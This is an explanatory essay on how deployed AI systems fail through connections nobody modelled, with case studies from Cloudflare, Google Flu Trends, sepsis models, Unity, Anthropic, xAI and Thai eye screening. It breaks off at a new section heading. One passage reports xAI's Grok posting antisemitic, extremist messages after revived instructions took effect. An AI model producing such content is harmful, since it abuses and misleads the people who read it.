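# How AI deployments fail through connections nobody modelled, and whether hazard analysis can find them first

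## What is an unmodelled coupling?

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model and the software, hardware and people around it, and it can fail even when the model works as its developers built it. Such failures come through a coupling, which is a connection through which a change in one system alters the behaviour of another. Some coupling is necessary, since, as O'Reilly's *Managing Coupling* points out, software components without it could not communicate. A coupling is dangerous when the people in charge do not know about it or misjudge it. An unmodelled coupling is one that is missing from the system's specification, or that is specified with a property the builders wrongly assumed would stay fixed.

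### The parts around the model

In an invented example, a grocery chain forecasts its bread sales with a machine-learning model. The model is a mathematical function that takes a row of numbers and returns one number, tomorrow's expected sales at one shop. Each input number is a feature, a measured property such as the loaves sold on the same weekday last week or the number of people a sensor counted at the door. Somebody has to write the code that defines each feature. A data pipeline, which is a series of programs run in order, copies records from the tills overnight, cleans them and computes the features. Serving software then runs the model and writes the forecasts to a file. Shop managers review the forecasts and change any that seem wrong, and a bakery bakes the final order. The tills and door sensor are upstream of the model because they supply its data, and the managers and bakery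 are downstream because they use its forecasts.

The model is a small part of most products. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015), drawing on experience at Google, suggested that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest being "glue code" that moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) describes a start-up that transcribes audio recordings and needs, besides its speech model, a website for uploads, a queue to process them and a way to take payment. Kästner's chapter *From Models to Systems* notes that teams can now get much of this infrastructure off the shelf, and that many products send prompts to a general-purpose model that an outside organisation trained and controls. Teams therefore have less code to write, but more of the system belongs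 to other organisations, which can change it.

### What a specification covers

The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page summarises terms that Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out in 1997. A requirement expresses what the customer wants, a domain assumption describes the world as it is with or without the software, and a specification describes something that programmers can directly implement. If the software meets its specification and the domain assumptions are true, the requirement should hold.

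For the bread forecaster, the requirement is that shops neither run out of bread nor throw much of it away. Part of the specification is to write one forecast per shop by 4 a.m. One domain assumption is that every loaf sold passes through a till. If a shop starts selling loaves from a stall outside with a cash box, the program still meets its specification, but the shop runs out of bread because the forecast doesn't account for the stall's sales.

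Because many of the problems lie in the assumptions, it helps to define "specification" more broadly than Zave and Jackson did, as everything the builders wrote down or assumed about a system's inputs, outputs, surroundings and required behaviour.

Learned models make a specification harder to write. Kästner contrasts a function that computes tax deductions, whose documentation can cite the tax code and require a positive income, with one that transcribes audio, whose documentation can say little more than that it should return the spoken text. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write the rule down, so they judge a model by its average performance on test data. Nobody has specified what the bread forecaster should predict for a particular row of numbers. If the numbers in a row change meaning, the row breaks no rule unless an engineer has added a check.

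### Three ways to miss a connection

Sometimes nobody drew the connection. Suppose the program that prepares the sales figures also reads a file of shop opening hours, because a programmer once wanted sales per hour as a feature. The staffing team maintains that file, and no diagram of the forecaster shows it. When the team reformats the file for a new rota system, the program starts reading nine hours as nineteen. Sales per hour appear to halve, and the forecasts fall at every shop.

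In other cases the builders drew the connection but assumed that some property of it would stay constant. The diagram has an arrow labelled "units sold" from the tills to the pipeline. Then the tills start recording a bag of six rolls as one unit instead of six. The numbers still arrive on time and in the right format, but the shops order about a sixth of the rolls they need.

The output can also go to someone the builders didn't know about. The staffing team finds the nightly forecast file and starts using it to decide how many cashiers to schedule. The forecasting team doesn't know this, and later changes the file from expected sales to loaves to order, which is expected sales minus yesterday's leftovers. The change suits the bakery, which asked for it, but on the morning after a slow day the shops now have too few cashiers. Queues grow, some customers leave, the tills record fewer sales,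 and the team next retrains the model on those sales.

The difference between these cases matters for any analysis that starts from a diagram, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An engineer who asks what might change about each arrow would probably catch the bag of rolls, but would not catch the opening-hours file, which has no arrow. In the staffing case, the forecasting team could audit every input it has and find nothing wrong.

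*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) defines the missing arrow precisely. Let D\* be the smallest set of inputs (data, code, configuration, software environment) whose values can change the result of some check, and D the set that the developers declared. The declaration is sound if D\* ⊆ D. Any input in D\* but not in D is a connection that the developers did not declare. This definition does not cover the bag of rolls example, because the till data was in D all along and only its meaning changed.

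Mukhopadhyay and Nalla looked for undeclared dependencies in 714 public pipelines that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that saves time by rerunning a step only when something on its declared list has changed. About two-thirds of the pipelines had at least one step that used local code missing from its list. The researchers then replayed each project's history and found that in 31% of the pipelines, DVC would at least once have reused a result after the code or settings behind it had changed. They inspected 40 of these events by hand. In 36 the undeclared dependency was real, and in 14 the change plausibly altered the result. Most of the missing connections they inspected therefore did no harm when the code or settings changed, which helps explain why nobody had noticed them. Public repositories are not a fair sample of industrial practice, and the study covers only code and settings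 inside a project, so its figures are weak evidence about couplings to sensors or outside services.

One of the pipelines runs the model that produces initial home values for the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which publishes the code. Until August 2024, the pipeline's DVC file listed the data, settings and outputs of each step but not the scripts that the steps ran. In January 2024, a programmer corrected one line in the script that measures how uniform and fair the valuations are. The old line capped estimates at 1 when it should have stopped them from falling below 1. Because the file did not list that script, DVC would have skipped the step and kept the old statistics. In the replay, 83 of the 264 saved changes before the office corrected the file led to out-of-date results, and none of the 141 changes afterwards did. The replay reconstructs what DVC would have done and does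 not establish that any homeowner received a wrong valuation.

### Broken parts, attacks and shifting data

Chip Huyen's *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022) defines a failure of a machine-learning system as the violation of one or more expectations of the system. This definition is broad enough to include cases where nothing has broken.

In a component failure, a part breaks. For example, the disk in the till server dies and a day of sales data is lost. If the pipeline records the missing day as a day without sales and the model cuts tomorrow's order, the failure has spread through an unmodelled coupling, and a full account of the incident must include both the dead disk and the coupling. An unmodelled coupling can also cause a failure when no part has broken, as in the examples of the opening-hours file and the bag of rolls. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal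 Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, make the general point that accidents can come from components that all work but interact unsafely.

A deliberate attack differs from an accidental failure in that somebody intends the harm. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, a review of 60 studies, and add that the consequences frequently overlap. Both can also happen through the same coupling. If the staffing team's accounts can write to the forecast file as well as read it, anyone who steals a staffing password can use that existing coupling to change the bread order.

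Distribution shift is the easiest of these ideas to confuse with unmodelled coupling. It means that live data has come to differ from the training data, whereas a coupling is a route by which a change reaches the system. The new way of counting rolls involves both, because the sales data shifts and the cause is a property the builders assumed was fixed. A slow change in taste from white bread to rye involves only a shift if the team expected tastes to change and planned to retrain. When the forecasting team redefines its output, an unmodelled coupling makes the cashier schedule wrong before the forecaster's own inputs have shifted.

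### Where the idea came from

Much of the vocabulary comes from the 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues. They borrowed the metaphor of technical debt, which the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 to describe the extra work that moving quickly now creates later. They argued that machine learning adds kinds of debt that ordinary software does not have.

Entanglement means that when the distribution of one input feature changes, the weight or importance of a model's other features may change as well. Sculley and colleagues called this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". This makes the effect of any coupling hard to predict, although entanglement is not itself an unmodelled coupling.

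An unstable data dependency is an input whose behaviour changes over time, often because another team owns it. For example, a model may have fitted itself to the error in a badly calibrated upstream signal. When the upstream team corrects the signal without notice, the model gets worse. In another of the paper's examples, a shop changes its product numbering and keeps both the old and new numbers as features. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, which the model still uses for some products. Both examples are the same kind of case as the bag of rolls.

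In the paper's terms, the staffing team is an undeclared consumer, meaning a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. Undeclared consumers can create hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world. The paper gives the example of two stock-market models at different investment companies. A bug in one may change what the other buys and sells, and no diagram at either company would show the link.

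The paper draws on engineering experience, its examples are mostly hypothetical, and it doesn't measure how often the problems it describes occur. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) finds the paper's patterns still relevant to systems built on language models, but notes that it predates problems such as prompt injection, in which an outsider puts instructions in text that a model reads. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the "debt" metaphor because it implies that a team could become debt-free, when dependence on data and context is inherent in applied machine learning. This objection seems stronger for some couplings than for others. Cook County removed one class of missing connection by completing a list of files, but no comparable list exists for the stock market.

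The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He described systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly they are coupled. Dulac and colleagues summarise interactive complexity as the potential for components to interact in unfamiliar, unplanned or unexpected ways, producing sequences of events that people cannot see or immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, the parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one rapidly affects the others. Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* defines tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give" between two items.

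A system can have one of these properties without the other. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives a dam as an example of a tightly coupled system with simple interactions, and a university as a complex system with plenty of slack, where a substitute can take an absent teacher's class. Three Mile Island had both properties. Four failures coincided there, and the operators could have easily handled any one of them on its own.

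Perrow treats coupling as a matter of degree, which differs slightly from the usage above, where a coupling is any connection that carries a change. An unmodelled coupling may be tight or loose. Its surprise corresponds to what he calls interactive complexity, and its tightness affects how far trouble spreads before anyone can step in. There is some slack if a manager reads the bread forecast at seven and can telephone the bakery, but none if the order goes straight to the ovens at four. Perrow also held that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, a claim that Dulac and colleagues dispute.

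### Which incidents count, and on what evidence

In his entry, Perrow does not count the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters as true system accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each of them. AI incidents call for some of the same strictness. A failure in a deployed system, such as a wrong answer from a model, counts as a case of unmodelled coupling only if somebody can name the connection that carried the change and there is reason to think the builders left it out or misjudged it.

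Identifying the connection behind a failure usually takes inside knowledge, so the best evidence is the operator's own post-mortem (a written account of what went wrong) or the finding of an official investigation. Press reports are weaker evidence because reporters seldom have the logs, though they can be good on when and where something happened and what bystanders saw. If the operator has not published a cause and no investigator has established one, the cause is undisclosed, however plausible the guesses.

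Even good evidence of this kind can be biased. Perrow observed that accident investigations are far from disinterested and tend to blame the operators at the lowest level, because new training then looks like a sufficient remedy and nobody has to overhaul the system. A company explaining its own outage has similar temptations, so its post-mortem is better evidence of which part affected which than of who should have known. Hindsight also affects official findings. Inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before an accident there, and afterwards described the plant as an accident waiting to happen.

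Perrow wrote that if investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, and no one examines the plants that had both and ran without trouble. Published AI incidents have the same gap. They can show that a kind of connection can cause harm, but calculating how often it does would require a count of the systems that have the same connection and have not failed.

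## How do upstream changes break a model that has not changed?

A machine-learning model relies on data and software that other people maintain, and those people can alter its behaviour without changing the model itself. The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 is an unusually well-documented case. Cloudflare's servers sit between its customers' websites and their visitors, passing on pages and filtering out attacks, so when the servers fail, visitors get an error page. The post-mortem that Cloudflare (2025) published the same day is detailed enough to trace the fault from a database setting to those error pages.

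### A permission change at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to give every request a bot score, which indicates whether a person or an automated program sent it. Customers write rules that block requests based on this score. The model uses about 60 features, and a "feature file" lists them for the software that runs it. A program rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in the network so that the model can keep up with attackers, who change their tactics quickly.

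The program builds the list by querying a database for the names of the columns in a table of features. Cloudflare spreads this data over many machines. Users query tables in a database called "default", and these tables pass the queries to tables in another database, "r0", which hold the data. Before 18 November, a user who requested a list of columns saw only the ones in "default".

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions so that users could also see the columns in "r0", to which they already had implicit access. The engineers wanted queries to run under each user's own account instead of a shared one, so that Cloudflare could set limits more precisely and keep one user's bad query from affecting others. The query behind the feature file selected columns by table name without filtering by database name, so it now returned columns from both databases and produced duplicate rows in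 the file.

The software that runs the model sets aside memory in advance for at most 200 features. When a file with more than 200 features arrived, Cloudflare's newer proxy (the program that handles web traffic) hit an error its code did not handle and crashed, so visitors got error pages. The older proxy, which Cloudflare was replacing, kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers on the older proxy who had rules to block bots would have turned away many real people, while those who didn't use the score saw no effect.

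Cloudflare attributed the fault to a past assumption that such a query would list only the columns in "default". The builders therefore knew about the connection between the database and the file, but they relied on a property of that connection that another team could change. The bag of rolls example involves the same kind of mistake.

The fault was hard to diagnose because it came and went. Engineers were rolling out the new permissions gradually, and the query, which ran every five minutes, produced a bad file only when it ran on a database machine that already had them. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which Cloudflare described as very unusual for an internal error. By coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page also went down, although another company hosts it and it shares nothing with Cloudflare's network. This led some of the staff to suspect an attacker was flooding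 both with traffic. The failure became constant once every database machine had the new permissions.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31. For the next hour and a half, the team concentrated on Workers KV, a storage service used by other Cloudflare products, because it had shown the first symptoms. At about 13:05 they routed Workers KV and Access, a login product, around the newer proxy, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had sent out an earlier, working version and most traffic was flowing again. Restarting the remaining services took until 17:06.

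Other connections between systems made the outage worse. The login page of Cloudflare's dashboard uses Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human. Turnstile failed to load, so most customers could not log in to change their settings. After the good file went out, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard for most of an hour. Debugging software that adds information to each unhandled error also used so much processing power that pages loaded slowly.

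### What Cloudflare's account leaves open

The figures in the post-mortem are not fully consistent. Cloudflare wrote that the feature file "doubled in size", and later that the new permissions ended up "more than doubling" the rows. But twice 60 is 120, well under the limit of 200. The file would have had to more than triple to pass the limit, and Cloudflare did not publish the number of rows in the bad file or explain where the rest came from. The times are also inconsistent. The text puts the start of the failures at 11:20 and the timeline puts it at 11:28. From either time, the main disruption lasted about three hours, yet Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, gives approximately two hours and ten minutes. These discrepancies cast little doubt on the mechanism, since Cloudflare published the query, the limit and the crash message.

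The post-mortem includes the code that crashed but not the reasons it was written that way. *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage*, a post on the software-failure blog Surfing Complexity, warns against assuming that the programmer was careless. A limit of more than three times the number of features in use may well have looked generous, and a programmer who believed that only Cloudflare's own software would write the file had little reason to plan for a bad file.

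If the file had only doubled, it would have fitted within the limit. Cloudflare does not discuss how the model would have scored traffic with each feature listed twice. The scores might have been unaffected, or slightly worse across the whole network, with no crash to alert anyone.

Cloudflare promised to check configuration files it generates itself as strictly as files from users, add more switches for turning features off across the whole network, stop error reports from using up system resources, and review how every proxy module behaves when something goes wrong. Before it had finished this work, a second outage on 5 December affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. InfoQ (2026) reported that both outages followed configuration changes that reached the whole network almost instantly, and that Cloudflare now planned to release such changes in stages, as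 it already did with software.

In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that this work was complete. The proxy now keeps its old configuration if it cannot read a new one, and lets traffic through if the old one is missing. The company expects that the November fault would now show up early in a release, when it had reached only a small percentage of traffic. That seems plausible for a file that makes the software crash. But the new rule does not help when a file is readable and its contents are wrong, and in most of the older cases the data was readable.

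### Search terms and diagnosis codes

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts doctor visits for flu-like illness, but its figures typically arrived two weeks late. Google Flu Trends tried to predict them from how often people searched for certain terms. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the service was predicting more than double the CDC's figure. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the service's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

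"The Parable of Google Flu" suggests that changes to Google's own search engine were a likely cause of Google Flu Trends' errors. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Somebody who searched for flu might now click on a suggested search about flu treatments, which added another flu-related search to the count. The same amount of illness could then produce more of the searches that the model relied on. Engineers had improved the search engine for its users, but had probably also changed the data used by a different Google service. They made such changes often, and Google's search blog listed 86 in June and July 2012 alone.

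The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so Lazer and colleagues used a public Google tool to find terms that correlated with the model's flu estimates and compared them with terms that correlated with the CDC's data. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold closely tracked the model's errors. Alarming news coverage, the most common explanation at the time, may have contributed by leading healthy people to search for flu, but it does not account for two years of overestimates, and the model had withstood earlier flu scares in the media.

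Part of the error probably came from how Google built the model rather than from the search engine. Its developers chose search terms from 50 million candidates to fit only 1,152 data points, so some terms were likely to match the flu season by chance. Lazer and colleagues called the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". It missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season, and Google revised it that year.

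The overestimates were also avoidable, because the CDC published the correct figures a couple of weeks later. A simple projection from the CDC's older reports had an average error about a third smaller than Google's. Combining the two, and using Google's recent errors to correct the next estimate, cut Google's error by more than half. The searches therefore still contained useful information, but nobody was using the CDC's reports to keep the model calibrated. Google changed the model again in October 2013, but *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, an evaluation of the following winter, suggested that problems remained.

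A change in hospital record-keeping had a similar effect on models that predict sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) examines how such models perform over time. It was the technical part of an investigation by MIT researchers and the health news outlet STAT. The commercial models are secret, so the researchers built replicas from the lists of features that two suppliers, Epic and Dascena, had disclosed. They used data from about 50,000 intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2008 and 2019.

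The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They trained a neural network on Epic's features using patients from 2008 to 2010. It scored 0.729 on other patients from those years and 0.723 on patients from 2011 to 2013. The score fell to 0.578 for 2014 to 2016 and to 0.525 for 2017 to 2019.

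In October 2015, the hospital had switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list of codes for diagnoses. Epic's features include chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, which the replica identified by their codes. Staff still recorded diabetes correctly after the switch, but under codes that were absent from the model's training data. When Yang and colleagues removed the diagnosis features and retrained the network on the same early patients, it scored 0.671 in the final period instead of 0.525.

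The diagnosis features had hardly been worth including, since they raised AUC only from 0.783 to 0.787 in networks trained on a mixture of all years. Sculley and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model still uses a shop's old product numbers after someone deletes the code that supplies them.

Yang and colleagues also tested logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. Its AUC fell by about 0.08 over the decade whether or not it used the diagnosis codes, so their conclusion that the new codes were a major cause of the decline fits the neural network much better than it fits logistic regression.

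Staff had also begun taking fewer samples for laboratory cultures early in a patient's stay. The models were supposed to predict sepsis, which the study defines partly by when doctors order those samples. The change in practice therefore moved the average recorded onset from 9 hours to 12.

According to STAT's summary of the investigation, quoted by MIT News, subtle shifts in data can cause the accuracy of popular healthcare algorithms "to plummet over time". The experiment found this in a replica that nobody retrained for a decade, but it did not measure the commercial products. A hospital that retrained its model after the switch could have avoided much of the loss.

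### A different mix of patients

In the spring of 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic changed how often the Epic Sepsis Model raised alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients on an average day, and the model raised alerts for 953 of them, or 9%. Three weeks after it, the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, but the number with alerts had risen by 43% to 1,363, or 21% of patients.

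Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. That can explain why a larger share of them set off alerts, but not why the total number of alerts rose. The rise must have come from new patients or from existing patients getting worse. At the University of Michigan, nurses reported getting too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

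The alert counts don't show that COVID-19 made the tool "ineffective", the word Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* uses. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and many of the alerts may have been right, given that more than a quarter of the patients in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died. Even correct alerts could have caused trouble, because nurses had less time than usual and hospitals had built many of their response procedures around bacterial sepsis. Those procedures may not suit patients with a virus.

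The arrival of COVID-19 patients was a distribution shift. If there was also an unmodelled coupling, it was downstream, where more serious illness in the city created extra work for nurses when they were least able to take it on. This is a weaker example than Cloudflare's because the study does not establish what Epic or the hospitals had assumed about the volume of alerts.

### Bad training data at Unity

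Upstream changes can also reach a model through its training data, and the damage then takes longer to repair. Unity makes software for building video games and sells advertising inside them. In Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), a statement to investors that May, chief executive John Riccitiello blamed two problems for a sharp slowdown in the advertising business. One was a platform fault that made Audience Pinpointer, a tool for targeting advertisements, less accurate. The other was that some of the company's training data had lost its value, partly due to Unity "ingesting bad data from a large customer".

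Unity estimated the effect on its business at about $110 million for 2022, with roughly 60% of it in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. Recovery was slow because the company had to rebuild the data, then train and improve its models, before advertisers would increase their spending again. It also delayed several new products because the people needed for them were repairing the data. Unity cut its forecast of revenue growth for the year from as much as 36% to between 22% and 28%. Unity (2022) reported that second-quarter revenue in the division that includes advertising fell 13% from a year earlier, to $158.5 million.

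Cloudflare restored most of its traffic minutes after it stopped the bad files, because the files had not altered the model. At Unity, models trained on the bad data would keep making poor predictions even after the bad data stopped arriving. Those models had changed, but only through routine training on the data they received.

Unity disclosed much less than Cloudflare. It did not say what was wrong with the customer's data or how long it took anyone to notice. It also gave a single figure for both problems and the delayed products, so the $110 million includes more than the cost of the bad data. Riccitiello was speaking to investors and had a reason to present the slowdown as a temporary, internal matter in "an otherwise healthy market". He admitted that Unity had "built more for growth and less for resiliency", and said it was installing systems to monitor its data and raise alarms, which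 suggests that its earlier monitoring was inadequate for this kind of problem.

### The software around a language model

A change to any of the software around a chatbot's language model can make the same model give worse answers. Before a user's message reaches the model, software chooses a server, adds standing instructions known as a system prompt, and decides how much of the earlier conversation to include. Other software then turns the model's output into text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word.

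Anthropic's Claude models gave poor answers in August and early September 2025, although the models themselves had not changed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problem to three separate bugs in the infrastructure that serves the models. The longest-lasting bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. In late August, a change to how Anthropic balanced work among its servers sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

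These percentages understate the effect on some people. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Later messages in a conversation also tended to go to the same server as earlier ones ("sticky" routing), so a user could get one poor answer after another while most others noticed nothing.

The other two bugs affected the step that turns the model's output into text, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains. A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted some output from three models for four to nine days. The remaining bug was in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip. It disrupted the operation that picks out the most probable next tokens and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The bug had been in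 the compiler before it did any visible harm.

Anthropic runs its models on three makes of chip, and each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on each make, so the complaints did not point to any one cause. Some users suspected Anthropic of deliberately weakening its models to save money. Anthropic denied ever doing so, and on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), it thanked users for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. It promised to make its quality tests more sensitive and run them in more places. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, objected that Anthropic apparently lacked unit tests, which check small pieces of code one at a time, and was just relying more heavily on tests of the whole model. Unit tests might well have caught the compiler bug, but they would have been less likely to catch the routing problem, which grew because of a change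 elsewhere in the system.

Claude Code had another run of bad answers in the spring of 2026, this time caused by changes in the product itself. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the service through which other developers use the models was unaffected. One cause was Anthropic's decision on 4 March to lower the models' default amount of reasoning to shorten long waits. Anthropic reversed this a month later after complaints.

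The second cause was a bug in a measure meant to save money and time. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. From 26 March, it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude continued tasks without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself. The deletions also stopped the software from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

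The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. When Anthropic later had its newer model, Opus 4.7, review the faulty code along with code from the other repositories involved, the model found the bug. Opus 4.6 did not find it. This was a single test on a known bug, but the result fits a fault that lay in how several pieces of software worked together.

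The last cause was a sentence Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April, telling the models to keep the text between their actions to 25 words and their final answers to 100 words unless a task required more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. When users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the sentence on 20 April. It now plans to test every system prompt change on each model and release risky changes gradually.

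Instructions also seem to have been the problem at xAI, whose chatbot Grok replies to users on the social network X. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to "an upstream code path" unexpectedly brought back old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. These affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports xAI's statement that Grok had drawn on existing posts even when they contained extremist views. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

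xAI's explanation may be incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that over the 4 July weekend, a few days before the update, xAI deliberately changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI's explanation is also far less detailed than Cloudflare's, and outsiders cannot use it to separate the effect of the revived instructions from that of the new one. The revived instructions are a plausible case of unmodelled coupling, but xAI had an obvious interest in blaming an accident.

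The episode then affected Grok again in a different way. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, xAI explained that Grok 4 has no surname and searched the internet when users asked for one. Some of its searches found a viral meme about the episode, in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Grok's output had become its own input through the public internet, a hidden feedback loop of the kind Sculley and colleagues described. xAI dealt with this by adjusting the prompts.

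### What the cases share

In the cases where the mechanism is known, the data stayed readable but changed in some other way. At Cloudflare the quantity changed. Each extra row named a real feature, but there were too many rows. The meaning changed in Google Flu Trends, where a search no longer indicated the same amount of illness, and in the sepsis replicas, where diabetes had a code the model had never encountered. At Anthropic in 2025, well-formed requests were misrouted, and at xAI, if its account is right, old instructions got back into the prompt.

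Most people who made the upstream changes were improving something. Cloudflare's database engineers wanted better security, Google wanted more helpful search results, and the hospital was adopting a newer standard. They could check their own systems and see that the change had worked. The harm appeared in a system that someone else was responsible for or that they had no reason to think about.

Faults lasted much longer when nothing visibly stopped working. Cloudflare's automated test raised an alarm within minutes of the first errors, and engineers had restored most traffic about three hours later. Anthropic's routing bug lasted a month, and Google Flu Trends gave high estimates for about two years. The Cloudflare incident included both visible and silent failures. The newer of its two proxies crashed on the bad file and showed every affected visitor an error page, while the older one kept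 running without an error and gave every visitor a score of zero.

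## How do a sensor's surroundings become an unplanned input?

A sensor records everything that reaches it, whether or not the builders thought of it as an input, so the light in a room or the car in the next parking space can affect a model. Nobody can warn the builders about these things, whereas at Cloudflare the database engineers could have warned the team that built the feature file.

Suppose the door sensor in the bread example shines an infrared beam across the shop entrance and counts each time something breaks it. The forecasting team calls this feature "customers", but the sensor also counts prams, dogs and a courier making four trips with a trolley. This does no harm while customers make up a steady share of the count, because the model has learned how many loaves go with a hundred interruptions. Then a manager hangs a banner beside the door, the wind blows it through the beam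 all day, and the bakery delivers far too much bread even though the sensor, the pipeline and the model have all worked as designed.

The brightness of a point in a photograph depends roughly on how much light falls on the object, multiplied by the share of that light the object reflects. A pale object in a dim room can therefore appear as bright as a dark one under a bright lamp. A model that reads photographs of eyes receives only this combined brightness, although its developers care about the eye, not the lighting.

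### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to 10 weeks. Google's deep-learning system detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in less than 10 minutes.

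Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied how nurses at 11 Thai clinics used a Google screening system. The researchers visited regularly over eight months to watch screenings and interview the nurses. Google's developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a certain standard. But the nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020), a review of AI in places with few resources, lists a lack of rooms suitable for taking high-quality images among the causes of these problems.

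When the system rejected an image, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected scan showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing pictures. The system also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had poor internet connections. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only 10 of them in the first two hours.

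The builders must have expected some bad images, because they set a threshold for rejecting them. They seem to have misjudged how many an ordinary clinic would produce and how much each rejection would burden the patient. The threshold kept the model from guessing, but it also meant that a patient photographed in a dim room could have to spend a day travelling. A laboratory test of accuracy could not have revealed this, because the burden arose outside the model. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), the study's lead researcher explained that the team then had eye specialists review rejected images alongside the patient's records, so patients no longer had to travel automatically.

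This fieldwork is now several years old, and later papers report good accuracy for the model but unsolved problems in its surroundings. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. A comment on that trial, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), noted that problems with slow internet, cameras and their operators still had no validated solutions.

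Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) cites an English evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes, which found that automated systems could cost-effectively replace the first human grader. People would still assess every case the software marked as diseased and review a random 10% of the cases it cleared. Reviewing a random sample helps with unplanned inputs because it can expose an error even if nobody has guessed the cause.

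### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

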